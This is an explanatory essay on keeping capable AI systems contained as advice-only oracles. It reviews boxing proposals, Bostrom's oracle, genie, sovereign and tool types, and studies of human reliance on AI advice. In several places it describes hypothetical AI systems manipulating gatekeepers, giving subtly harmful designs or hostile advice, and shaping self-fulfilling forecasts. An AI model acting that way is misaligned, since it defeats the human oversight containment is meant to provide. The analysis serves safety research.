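# Advice and Action in the Containment of Capable AI Systems

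## What is a contained AI that only gives advice?

In AI safety, containment means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through channels its operators have chosen. Researchers have proposed it mainly for systems that might come to outthink the people who run them, since a system with flawed goals can do less damage if it has access to less. A perfectly sealed system would be useless, so every proposal leaves some way for results to come out. In one long-standing version, the system only gives advice. People ask it questions, read its answers, and make every decision about what to do next.

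Much of the disagreement about this arrangement is over what a few words mean. Suppose a laboratory owns a very capable AI system that runs on computers in a locked room with no network connection. A pharmacologist uses the room's only screen to ask how to cure a disease. Hours later, the screen shows the structure of a new compound, a recipe for making it and a dose.

The pharmacologist is an operator, a person who questions a contained system and decides what to do with its answers. The screen is a channel, any path by which what the system produces reaches people or machines outside it. The laboratory chose the screen, but there can also be unplanned channels. A technician opens one by carrying a disk out of the room for repair, and a stray radio signal from the hardware might open another.

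The recipe on the screen is advice, meaning output that has an effect only if a person chooses to use it. If the pharmacologist ignores it, no one makes the drug. Now suppose the laboratory connects the system to a machine that starts synthesizing the drug as soon as the recipe is complete. The same text is now an action, because it takes effect without a further human decision.

An oracle is an AI system that is allowed only to answer questions. The LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A tool AI calculates and displays options for a person to adopt or reject, without pursuing a goal of its own, much as a route planner does for a driver. An agent is a system whose outputs are selected for the outcomes they bring about, either by training or by a search the system runs. A system can be both an oracle and an agent, because "oracle" describes what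 it is allowed to do and "agent" describes how its outputs are selected. The machine in the locked room might show a certain compound because it fits the chemistry best, or because showing it leads to more recoveries, or more computing power for the system, than any other text the screen could display.

The LessWrong entry on oracles makes the same distinction, following a taxonomy that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser published from a draft by Daniel Dewey. It separates goal-directed agents whose goal is to inform from systems with no goals, which it does not count as AI. It describes three systems of the second kind, an advisor, a question-answerer and a predictor. Operators would ask an advisor whether they should treat the patients with the new drug, and a question-answerer what the drug does in the liver. They would give a predictor the patients' records and get back probabilities of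 survival.

Release has two senses. In the narrow sense, operators release a system when they knowingly lift its restrictions, for example by plugging in a network cable. In the wide sense, a system is released once it gains effective influence over the world, whether or not anyone lifted a restriction. If the laboratory makes the compound and a million people swallow it, nobody has released the system in the narrow sense, but people disagree about whether it has been released in the wide sense.

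### From sealed laboratories to the oracle

The hope that a superior machine would advise people is older than any plan for confining one. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes a 1960s passage in which the statistician I. J. Good called the first "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition already makes the machine an adviser. By 1970 Good had seen a problem with this, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) reproduces in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good replied that the machine could recommend who should operate it, recommend that they be paid well, and select older men who weren't afraid of losing their jobs. Robots later replace the operators in Good's scenario, but it begins with people accepting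 the machine's recommendations.

In *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (1986) gave a detailed design for a laboratory that lets results out while keeping dangerous things in. Drexler feared molecular machines that could copy themselves and spread, but still wanted people to be able to experiment with them. The laboratory is sealed and the size of a thumb. A user plugs it into a home computer and steers a simulated arm on the screen, while a real arm inside moves real molecules. The workspace is no wider than a human hair, and is surrounded by layers of sensors, a charge that incinerates the contents if anything punctures the shell, and a diamond sphere that holds in the pressure. Only information leaves the laboratory. When someone invents something useful inside, the public reviews the design for safety before separate machines, limited to making what their programs specify,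 build it outside. Drexler valued this "chance to pause between design and release".

The same chapter relies on other safeguards for thinking machines: redundancy, diversity of design, and AI systems that check one another. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, credited Drexler with the view that people could also confine superhuman intelligences, by rules or by physical barriers, and then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge disagreed because he thought a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would in time offer them "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. He also doubted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would leave the device clearly inferior to unrestricted ones, and competition would favor those more dangerous devices.

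Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analyzed the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box*, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines*. They defined an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They studied oracles because the general problem of a superintelligent system with flawed goals and great power to direct the future had proved considerably harder than expected, and a narrower system might be easier to control. Their definition counts answering as an act, the only one left to the system, whereas the everyday contrast between advising and acting would not.

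The precautions they examined work in layers. The most obvious is physical isolation, which the field calls boxing. In the laboratory's case, this means the locked room and the missing network cable. But isolation doesn't restrict the AI's answers, because operators still need to read them on the screen. Operators can therefore also limit the questions they ask. They might ask whether a known compound slows the disease, but not ask for a plan to reorganize the country's hospitals around eradicating it.

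Even when a question is narrow, a person reads the system's answer, and people have psychological weaknesses. A system that models its readers well could get past a barrier by manipulating the people who guard it, which security specialists call social engineering. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into letting it out, tested the same weakness. Managing staff is therefore a safety measure, like the lock on the door, and a laboratory has to decide who may question the system and who monitors the questioner. The last layer is shaping the system's motives, which means trying to build it so that its goals require nothing beyond answering. According to LessWrong, the paper also covers ways to measure an oracle's accuracy and identifies problems with trying to program a system to only answer questions.

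One argument is that the last layer makes the others pointless. According to LessWrong, an oracle that is also an agent is never cut off from the world, since questions go in and answers come out. If it is intelligent enough to have a deep impact through those two openings, it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human goals. Anyone who knew how to specify such goals could build a safe unrestricted system instead. This argument works well against a plan that relies on motives alone. It is less convincing against the layers taken together, because the box, the limited questions and the rules for staff are there in case the goals came out somewhat wrong. These measures may help only partly in that case, but the argument gives no reason to think they wouldn't help at all.

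Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". Later summaries are slightly firmer. According to the LessWrong entry, they concluded that oracles are "probably" safer.

### Bostrom's four types

Two years later, Bostrom compared the oracle with three other designs in a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, summarized the chapter for an online reading group and commented on it. The four types, which Bostrom calls castes, are easiest to tell apart by who decides what will happen and who carries it out.

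| Type | Who decides | Who acts | Asked about the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The operator, after reading an answer | The operator | It displays a compound and a recipe |
| Genie | A person gives a high-level command; the system works out the means | The system, which then waits for the next command | Told to cure the disease, it runs the laboratory and the trials, then stops |
| Sovereign | The system, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range | The system | It starts work on the disease without waiting for a request |
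| Tool | The person, who picks among displayed options | The person | It ranks compounds by predicted effect |

The names "oracle" and "sovereign" are slightly misleading because they sound grand but can apply to ordinary systems. Bostrom counts pocket calculators as oracles that are superhuman within a narrow field, and Grace points out that an AI that simply held an office job would count as a sovereign. But anyone who can build a good oracle that answers questions in every field can probably build a generally capable AI of any type.

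Bostrom thought there was little difference between genies and sovereigns. The line between genies and oracles can also blur, because a designer can make a genie describe what it will do before doing it. A person who can cancel the action after this preview has taken back part of the decision. Grace doubts that a preview helps much when the system has misunderstood what people value. The future is large and the description has to be short, so the system will mention a detail only if it already suspects that the detail would bother people. A system that doesn't know how it is wrong about human values will leave out the fatal detail.

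Bostrom did see a reason to prefer oracles to genies. Operators who plan to confine a genie tightly might as well give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead. He also thought an oracle could be useful even if its goals differ from its operators' goals. Still, the ranking of the four types by safety is less obvious than it looks. An oracle that works exactly as its builders intended gives its power to whoever is asking, and that person may have bad aims. Each type can also more or less emulate the others. For example, a pharmacologist who asks an oracle for synthesizer commands and forwards them unread has turned it into a genie. The types therefore differ as approaches to control, but hardly at all in what they could finally achieve.

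In the table, the oracle and the tool have the same entries under "who decides" and "who acts". They are supposed to differ in whether they have a goal, but people dispute whether that difference survives in a very capable system. Yudkowsky, in an old reply that Grace quotes, argued that correct answers are a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a system that finds them must be a powerful optimizer and needs goals just to decide how to think. A participant in the following week's discussion, *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, took Bostrom to be arguing that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, which would give tools the same problems as agents. The participant was not persuaded, and thought tools safer because people can see much more of what goes on inside them. An agent seems unlikely to emerge during a search by a present-day constraint solver, a program that looks for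 values satisfying a list of conditions.

Grace suggests that the four types differ on two separate scales. One is oversight, or how much continuing say people have in what the system does. The other is goal-directedness, or how far the system acts on a set of preferences. The two mostly trade off, because a system that people steer closely has less need to steer itself. But Grace can imagine an "autonomous tool" low on both, such as a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes accurate popular books without aiming at any particular result.

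### Four ways to draw the line

People usually apply one of four tests, often without noticing which, when they call one output advice and another action. One test is where the output goes, so that output shown on a screen or printed on paper counts as advice and output fed to a machine counts as action.

Or they ask who makes the last decision. If a person must approve the output before anything happens, it is advice. The earlier definitions of advice and action use this test, which is similar to Grace's scale of oversight.

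Another approach is to ask how the system selected its output. An answer then counts as an action if the system produced it because of the effects it would have, even if the answer is only a sentence on a screen. The definition of an agent and Grace's scale of goal-directedness both depend on this test.

Finally, people ask whether the reader could have checked the output. If the reader lacks the knowledge or time to evaluate a recommendation, and so can only obey or ignore it, it works more like an order than advice.

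The four tests agree in easy cases, such as a calculator that displays a sum, which counts as an adviser on all of them. A few changes to the laboratory make a harder case. Suppose the cable to the synthesis machine is in place, but the machine will not start until the pharmacologist presses a button marked "approve". The system learned chemistry by imitating recipes that chemists had published, and it was never rewarded for the results of a recipe. It has now produced a recipe with four hundred steps that combines reactions nobody in the building has worked with. The pharmacologist has only until the evening to review it, and presses the button.

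The wiring test classifies this case as action, because the recipe goes straight to a machine. The last-decision test classifies it as advice, because a person had to approve the recipe. The selection test also classifies it as advice, because the system put the recipe together by imitation, without regard to its effects. The checking test classifies it as action, because no one could have reviewed four hundred unfamiliar steps in an afternoon. Small changes to the set-up change these verdicts. If the developers had trained the system on whether patients recovered, the selection test would switch to action, even though the approval button stayed the same. If the laboratory cut the cable and had a technician type the four hundred steps into the machine by hand, the wiring test would switch to advice, even though the same drug would reach the same patients.

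## How can advice alone have the effects of action?

Critics of oracles argue that even a sealed system acts on the world through the people who read its answers, such as the technician who types in the recipe by hand.

Vinge's warning about "helpful advice" from a much faster mind is an early version of the argument. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who allow them only limited data access to the outside. If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, a year for the prisoner passes in about 32 seconds for the masters. The prisoner could spend ten years on the wording of one message while the masters waited just over five minutes.

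Vinge gave this prisoner a human mind running at high speed, which he called "weak superhumanity". He doubted that speed could replace ability, and asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight. Speed doesn't replace information either. If the prisoner wants to know how a guard takes a remark, and the guard needs a minute to reply, the wait feels like almost two years to the prisoner. The thought experiment therefore gives good reason to think the advice would be well prepared, but less reason to think it would work the first time. It also assumes that the prisoner wants to get out.

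### Alice's arms and legs

A newer argument doesn't depend on the AI planning an escape. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares present it in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI system that may talk to only one person, Alice, through whom its developers hope to get miraculous new technology. To build it, Alice will almost certainly have to do many things that she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she then serves as the AI's arms and legs.

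Advice can have the effects of action even if nobody can talk Alice into anything. Suppose she works from a list of projects that her employer has approved. She builds the designs that the system supplies for them, ignores whatever else it writes, and would never connect it to a network. Her employer decides that she will build, say, a water purifier, but the system's design determines what goes into the filter, what the filter releases as it wears out, and everything else about the purifier that Alice cannot judge. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a smart enough AI probably could manipulate even a paranoid gatekeeper, but they treat that as a separate point.

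In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) worried about people wielding powers that no human could have invented. He compared them to politicians who can launch nuclear weapons they couldn't have invented themselves. One commenter on the essay described an oracle's advice as its actuator, the part of a machine that moves things. The commenter added that the weaker an AI's actuators are, the less it can do for its owners.

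### Four routes from an answer to its effects

Advice can affect the world through persuasion, by changing what its reader believes or wants. Suppose a laboratory director asks a contained system every month how to save money. Each reply includes a sound argument for cutting the night shift, and eventually the director dismisses the person who monitors the system at night. The director made the decision, and may even have been right about the budget.

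There is good evidence that current systems can change people's opinions when instructed to. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. In one, chatbots argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition. They raised support by about 20 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, while a human advocate's campaign video raised it by about 13.5. The comparison favors the chatbots somewhat, because the video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation had seven turns. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, when any effect is likely to be largest.

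Changing what people do with their money seems to be harder. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with a chatbot, some with another person, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot's advice much more convincing than the human advice. But average donations were about £26 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a person and £30 without advice, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

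This counts against the idea that convincing advice automatically changes what people do, but nobody had told the chatbot to raise or lower donations, and it mostly went along with its users. When it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. When the same model was asked for its own choice outside a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. A system trained to change donations might have had more effect.

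A design can also have effects its user doesn't know about. Suppose an aircraft engineer asks an AI system for a lighter alloy, and the system designs one that passes every strength test the company uses but turns brittle after ten winters. Nobody persuaded the engineer of anything false, since the alloy really is light and was strong when tested. Alice's case is another example. The alloy's brittleness may be an accident that the system could not have foreseen either. But if the system selects its designs for some further result, it may have chosen this alloy because it turns brittle. The engineer sees the same test results either way.

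A self-fulfilling prediction is a forecast that becomes true, or closer to true, because people read it. No one has to build anything for it to have an effect. For example, a health ministry asks the system whether a common antibiotic will run short this winter. The system forecasts a shortage, and the ministry publishes the forecast. Pharmacies immediately order three months' supply, and by January the shelves are empty. A forecast of ample supply might also have come true, since nobody would have hoarded.

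*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt et al., 2019) analyzes why this matters for a system rewarded for correct answers. In its diagrams, arrows run from a system's choices to the events they affect and on to its reward. Whether an answer is correct depends on the state of the world, which depends partly on the answer once people have read it. The system therefore has an incentive to influence the world, even though its only task is to describe it. In the ministry's case, the system would do best by giving the forecast most likely to come true once people have read it.

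People may even react to an adviser whose answers they never see. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, constructed a game in which a defender does worse with an honest adviser on her side. The defender can guess a hidden fact or decline to guess. Without an adviser she declines, because she would lose 10 points for a wrong guess. Her attacker then does best with a move that leaves her with 3 points. With an adviser that privately tells her the fact, she always guesses correctly. The attacker knows this and switches to another move, which leaves her with 2.

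Answers that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Someone asks a company's system for the average salary in a team of ten, and it answers 50,000 dollars. Someone else asks for the average without Maria, and it answers 48,000. A reviewer who checked each answer separately would have approved both, because neither reveals anyone's pay. But the ten people earn 500,000 dollars in total and the other nine earn 432,000, so Maria earns 68,000. One common precaution is to reset the system after each question, which *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists as a way to stop an oracle from manipulating users over a long series of answers. A reset would not protect Maria, because the people who read the answers can do the subtraction themselves.

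### The trade-off between usefulness and safety

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers could easily make an AI harmless by burying its computers under a dozen meters of concrete. It would also be useless. Their case that no contained system can be both safe and useful seems to rest on three premises:

1. Operators gain from a contained system only if its answers change what people do.
2. The answers most worth having are ones that people could not have found and cannot fully check.
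3. People who act on an answer that they cannot check bring about whatever follows from it, including any harm.

It follows that operators can get the most valuable results only by giving up some of the protection of containment and accepting harm that they have no way to screen out. The premises don't support Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim that once people let the AI affect the world, "you lose the safety in the process". A system that answers one yes-or-no question a day affects the world, but its operators have given up very little safety compared with the concrete.

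Mattsson and colleagues proved a trade-off of this kind in a much simpler setting. A defender and an attacker play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the rules but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. An adviser with no such limits helps the defender, but it can't tell the two apart, so everything it writes is public. They proved that any advice that always lets the defender work out her best strategy also always lets an equally capable attacker work out his. The attacker can use the same advice to find her best strategy, then find his own by solving a set of linear equations, which computer scientists believe is easier than solving the game from scratch.

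The adviser in this theorem has good intentions, and the harm comes entirely from a second reader of its advice. Mattsson and colleagues give an everyday example. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy. But when a user wanted to prepare for a coworker's attempts to make them unhappy, it listed what those attempts might look like, and a bully could get the same list by asking the same question.

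The same paper also shows that advice can become more helpful without becoming more harmful. In one example there are four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation lets the defender win in two of them and lets the attacker win in the other two. If the adviser always announces the situation, the defender wins half the time, as she would with no adviser. If it announces only the two situations that favor her, and otherwise sends a message with no information, she wins three times out of four. Withholding the other two situations therefore makes the advice both safer and more useful. But the adviser has to know which facts help which side, and operators who don't trust their system can't let it choose which facts to withhold.

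Several replies challenge one of the argument's premises. One holds that a system's influence can't go beyond what people choose to build. This challenges premise 3 by denying that people who use an answer are open to whatever might follow. Such choices do narrow the range of possible harm. A hospital that only ever makes medicines will not end up with a power station, and in Drexler's scheme the public would review each design before anyone built it outside the sealed laboratory. But Alice's employer also chose the water purifier. People choose a thing under a description, such as "a light, strong alloy", and the harm may lie in something that the description leaves out. The reply also doesn't cover persuasion and self-fulfilling predictions, which can do damage without anyone building anything.

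Premise 2 is easier to attack, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A computer might need years to find two large prime numbers whose product is a given number, but anyone with software for long multiplication can confirm the result in a moment. Mathematical proofs can work the same way, if the system writes them so that a simple program can check every step. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim about valuable answers, since in these cases people get an answer they could not have found and don't have to trust its source.

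Checking answers helps less with inventions. Yudkowsky and Soares write about verifying that an invention does what its maker says "and nothing else", and the absence of other effects is hard to verify. Multiplying two primes quickly shows whether they are the factors of a given number, but no equally quick test shows that a drug has no effect on the patient's children. Even a provably correct answer can do harm. Much encryption relies on the difficulty of finding such primes, so whoever has them may be able to read other people's messages. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* favors narrow mathematical oracles but still warns that oracles limited to one domain can pose safety risks. The size of the trade-off depends on how much of what people want from a very capable system is as easy to check as a product of primes, which is an open question.

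Another reply is that people can refuse advice, wait, or ask someone else. Refusal prevents the harm in premise 3, since an answer that nobody acts on harms nobody, but by premise 1 it also gives up the benefit. Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, consider chess players whose adviser may want them to lose, where the odds make it better to always ignore the adviser than to always obey it. Such players benefit from the adviser only if they can tell its good moves from its bad ones. Waiting and asking others are more promising than refusal, because several people with more time can check an answer that one person couldn't. Both therefore challenge premise 2, and they work to the extent that the extra time and people help with checking.

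Many people follow an AI's advice even though they are free to refuse it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed their health, careers or relationships, about 75% reported two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of those who had only chatted about hobbies, so part of the 75% may reflect easy suggestions or a readiness to say yes. Still, more than 60% reported following advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes.

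A hospital experiment in China found that a chatbot's advice to patients can change what doctors order, even though the doctors are free to refuse. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor, in a trial that covered more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot could not prescribe anything or contact a doctor. It usually attached warnings when it mentioned medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of the patients with access used it, but across the whole group with access, the share of visits that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share that included tests rose by 2.7 points, from 23%.

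The advice passed through two people, a patient and a doctor, and still shifted treatment in the direction of the chatbot's bias. Chen, Li and colleagues trace that bias to developers' caution about legal liability, so it required no scheming by the system. They also found that the effects were largely absent among doctors who emphasized strict authority, and concentrated among those open to patients' views. The ability to refuse advice is therefore a safeguard for people who are disposed to refuse it, but those doctors would presumably have resisted good advice from their patients just as firmly.

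People can always refuse an AI's advice, but competition may leave those who firmly refuse with less influence over time. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* suggests that if technological progress speeds up, people may need AI advice just to understand events, and those who rely on it more may gain outsized influence. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* argued more crudely that because keeping people in the loop is slow, an operator who does so might be overrun by the robot army of one who doesn't.

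Real prisoners seem to offer a more encouraging precedent. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread Byzantine Laser started on a role-playing game's forum, a participant named Arenamontanus relayed a colleague's observation that many prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet very few get out that way. A prison has rules, checks on decisions and penalties for disloyal guards, so escaping by argument is harder than persuading one person. Byzantine Laser added that a friendly guard would still have to get the prisoner past another guard at the front door. AI laboratories could copy this by giving control of the outside connections to people who never talk to the AI.

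The prison comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single clever conversation will free an AI, as long as the AI is not vastly more persuasive than a human prisoner. But it doesn't challenge any of the three premises, because none of them is about persuasion or release. Arenamontanus pointed out in the same thread that "freeing" an AI might just mean following some innocuous-looking advice, or building something. The comparison would be relevant to the trade-off only if the prisoners did useful work. Many do, but the guards understand the products they make, such as chairs, so the prison can sell them without much danger.

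## Can people tell good advice from harmful advice?

Being free to refuse advice protects people only if they refuse the harmful advice. The operator must be able to see the difference between sound and harmful designs, and approve or reject them on that basis.

Researchers call this ability appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. How often someone agrees with an AI is a poor measure of either. If the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, an operator who approves everything without checking makes the right decision 90 times but also accepts all ten errors.

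### Chess with a hidden adversary

The hardest version of the task is using an adviser that may be working against you. Chess is convenient for studying this because programs play far better than any human and every game ends with a clear result. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* describes how researchers could do so with four AI players: an advisee, its opponent, and two oracles. One oracle learns to make the advisee win, and the other learns to make it lose. The advisee gets one of the oracles at random and knows the odds of getting each, but not which one it has.

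Before each move, the oracle sends a message, which might be a single move or several moves with reasons. The advisee has already chosen its own move and can only keep it or switch to one the oracle proposed, so the researchers can see whether the advice changed anything. The first advisees have to be machines because the training takes millions of games, but people could replace them later.

The main result would be the probability of friendliness below which the advisee ignores an oracle. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for containment than one of 20%, because an advisee with the lower threshold can get something useful out of a source it mostly distrusts.

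Sometimes it makes sense to follow a distrusted adviser without judging the advice. Suppose there is a prize behind one of ten doors, and only the oracle knows which. A player who guesses wins one time in ten, so a player who thinks the oracle is 15% likely to be friendly should open the door it names. A chess player in a hopeless position has the same reason to follow advice, and a health ministry facing an epidemic with no other remedy might too. None of them is judging whether the advice is good, so the researchers would need to exclude such cases from the results.

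A hostile oracle has to find moves that look good to a human but turn out badly several moves later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended obviously terrible ones. This takes knowledge of people as well as chess. The best move can look bizarre, so a friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker move whose point the player can see. It can't prove its good intentions in words, since a hostile oracle could send the same words. A player who can't tell the two apart therefore loses some of the benefit of a friendly adviser.

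In another version of the test, the player hears several advisers at once, most of them hostile, and can let them argue. Volunteers played two games much like this in 2023, with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first, in which a weak player named Alex faced a computer with help from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. Alex's rating was roughly 800 to 900, the advisers' were up to about 1600, and the computer probably played at 1200 to 1300. Alex won, although by the usual rating formula a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points.

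Alex had not worked out whom to trust, though. At the end he thought it 70% likely that one of the two liars was the honest adviser. Zane, the honest one, had once recommended a queen move that would have been a mistake. A liar called it a plot, and Alex took the liar's advice and played a better move. Later he turned down a sound sacrifice from Zane because it looked suspicious. The liars had mostly suggested good moves in the first half of the game to win his trust, and the computer made some simple blunders. An operator could likewise do well for a while without being able to tell which adviser is honest.

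The second game went worse. Max, who was new to chess, had three advisers rated about 1900, two of them again liars, and played a computer officially rated 1400. He had trouble with chess notation and was short of time. At the decisive moment a liar suggested a capture, the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder, and Max made the capture anyway. He said afterwards that he was sure this adviser had been lying, but he hadn't realized there were two liars.

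Two games can't establish how often people recognize bad advice, especially as nobody played comparison games with only honest advisers. But they suggest why bad advice is harder to recognize when the gap in skill between adviser and player is wider. Max could follow a line of play for only a move or two, so his advisers argued from general principles, and a dishonest adviser can find a plausible principle to support almost any move.

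### Trust with and without feedback

A chess player often learns within a few moves that advice was bad, but an engineer may learn it only when a new alloy turns brittle after ten winters. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this difference in delay matters.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard enough that 90 students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for, so some participants had an adviser that was always right, some had one that was always wrong, and some had one that was right half the time. Participants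 saw the correct answer after every conversation in the first experiment, which had 123 students, but not in the second.

When people got this feedback, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without it, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Jones and colleagues concluded that the two were about equally persuasive. People seem to have learned which adviser to trust from seeing the correct answers, and little or nothing from the quality of the advisers' arguments. Their trust was high in the first conversations and fell only when they saw evidence of errors.

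A good record can also make a later falsehood more dangerous. In the first experiment, 24 participants had four conversations with an adviser that was right each time, and then a fifth in which it argued for a false answer. It still persuaded them at a rate well above chance, though the size of the effect is uncertain because the group was so small. The liars in Alex's game used the same approach, but less successfully.

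Jones and colleagues also looked for an advantage in arguing for the truth, and found one only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Similarly, in earlier research they review on human advisers, people could sometimes recognize a poor adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much less accurate than their own. This is a difficulty for containment because an oracle is most valuable on subjects people don't know well, where they are less able to spot bad advice.

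AI's persuasive ability makes the problem worse. In other experiments that Jones and colleagues describe, AI systems convinced people of both true and false statements more effectively than human participants could, and changed political opinions as effectively as expert consultants. In their own fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking hard resisted best. A laboratory could consider this when it chooses its operators.

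An operator who can't judge an answer could say so, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people with an AI at hand rarely do. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that the AI almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

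In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and those who could ask for its advice declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the next experiment, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 when advice was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When the advice appeared on the screen without participants asking for it, the rate at which they declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

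Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. This seems too strong, because the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot has answered a hundred everyday questions correctly has some reason to trust it about a film, and little to lose if it is mistaken. But this defense doesn't apply to the operators of a contained system. They would also be relying on its past record, and a record of good answers can't rule out a bad one if the system has something to gain by waiting to give it.

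Financial incentives helped somewhat. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. When the researchers reminded people of these stakes before each question, those with access to AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, and answered correctly 16% of the time instead of 11%. They also asked for advice less often. People without AI still declined far more often, 41% of the time. Ten cents is a small incentive, and an operator who might poison a city would presumably be more careful. Being careful can lead people to ask for less advice or wait longer, but it doesn't give them a way to tell whether a particular answer is true, and any legal duty of human review has the same problem.

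### Advice that has to work in a laboratory

The experiments described so far measured what people believed or answered. In a few recent studies, people had to use the advice to complete a task, usually at a laboratory bench, where a failed experiment can reveal that the advice was wrong.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience. All ten attempted a common, harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use a chatbot and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with the chatbot succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

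The study had only ten participants. If the chatbot made no difference and four of them were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would put at least three of those four in the chatbot group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the chatbot group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group, but the successes it describes add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The study showed that such an experiment is feasible, but not that the advice helped.

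*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger trial, gave 153 novices eight weeks to work on a set of biology tasks. Half could use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the rest had only the internet. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to complete the core tasks. In fact, 4 of 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did 5 of 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

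The group with AI got further through most of the tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may instead have made success less likely. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

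Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had the AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. As in the experiments with an answer key, results seem to have lowered people's trust.

It is easier to lose trust in an adviser overall than to identify which of its answers are wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks from this trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. They looked closely at the step of choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted only 4 of 60 people in the AI group as choosing wrongly, but the notebooks showed that 27 had used the wrong materials in their last attempt. Some may have made the mistake on their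 own, but having an AI to consult didn't prevent it.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might well find a larger benefit. Better models would make novices more successful without making them better at checking advice. Novices would also see fewer of the failures that made participants less trusting.

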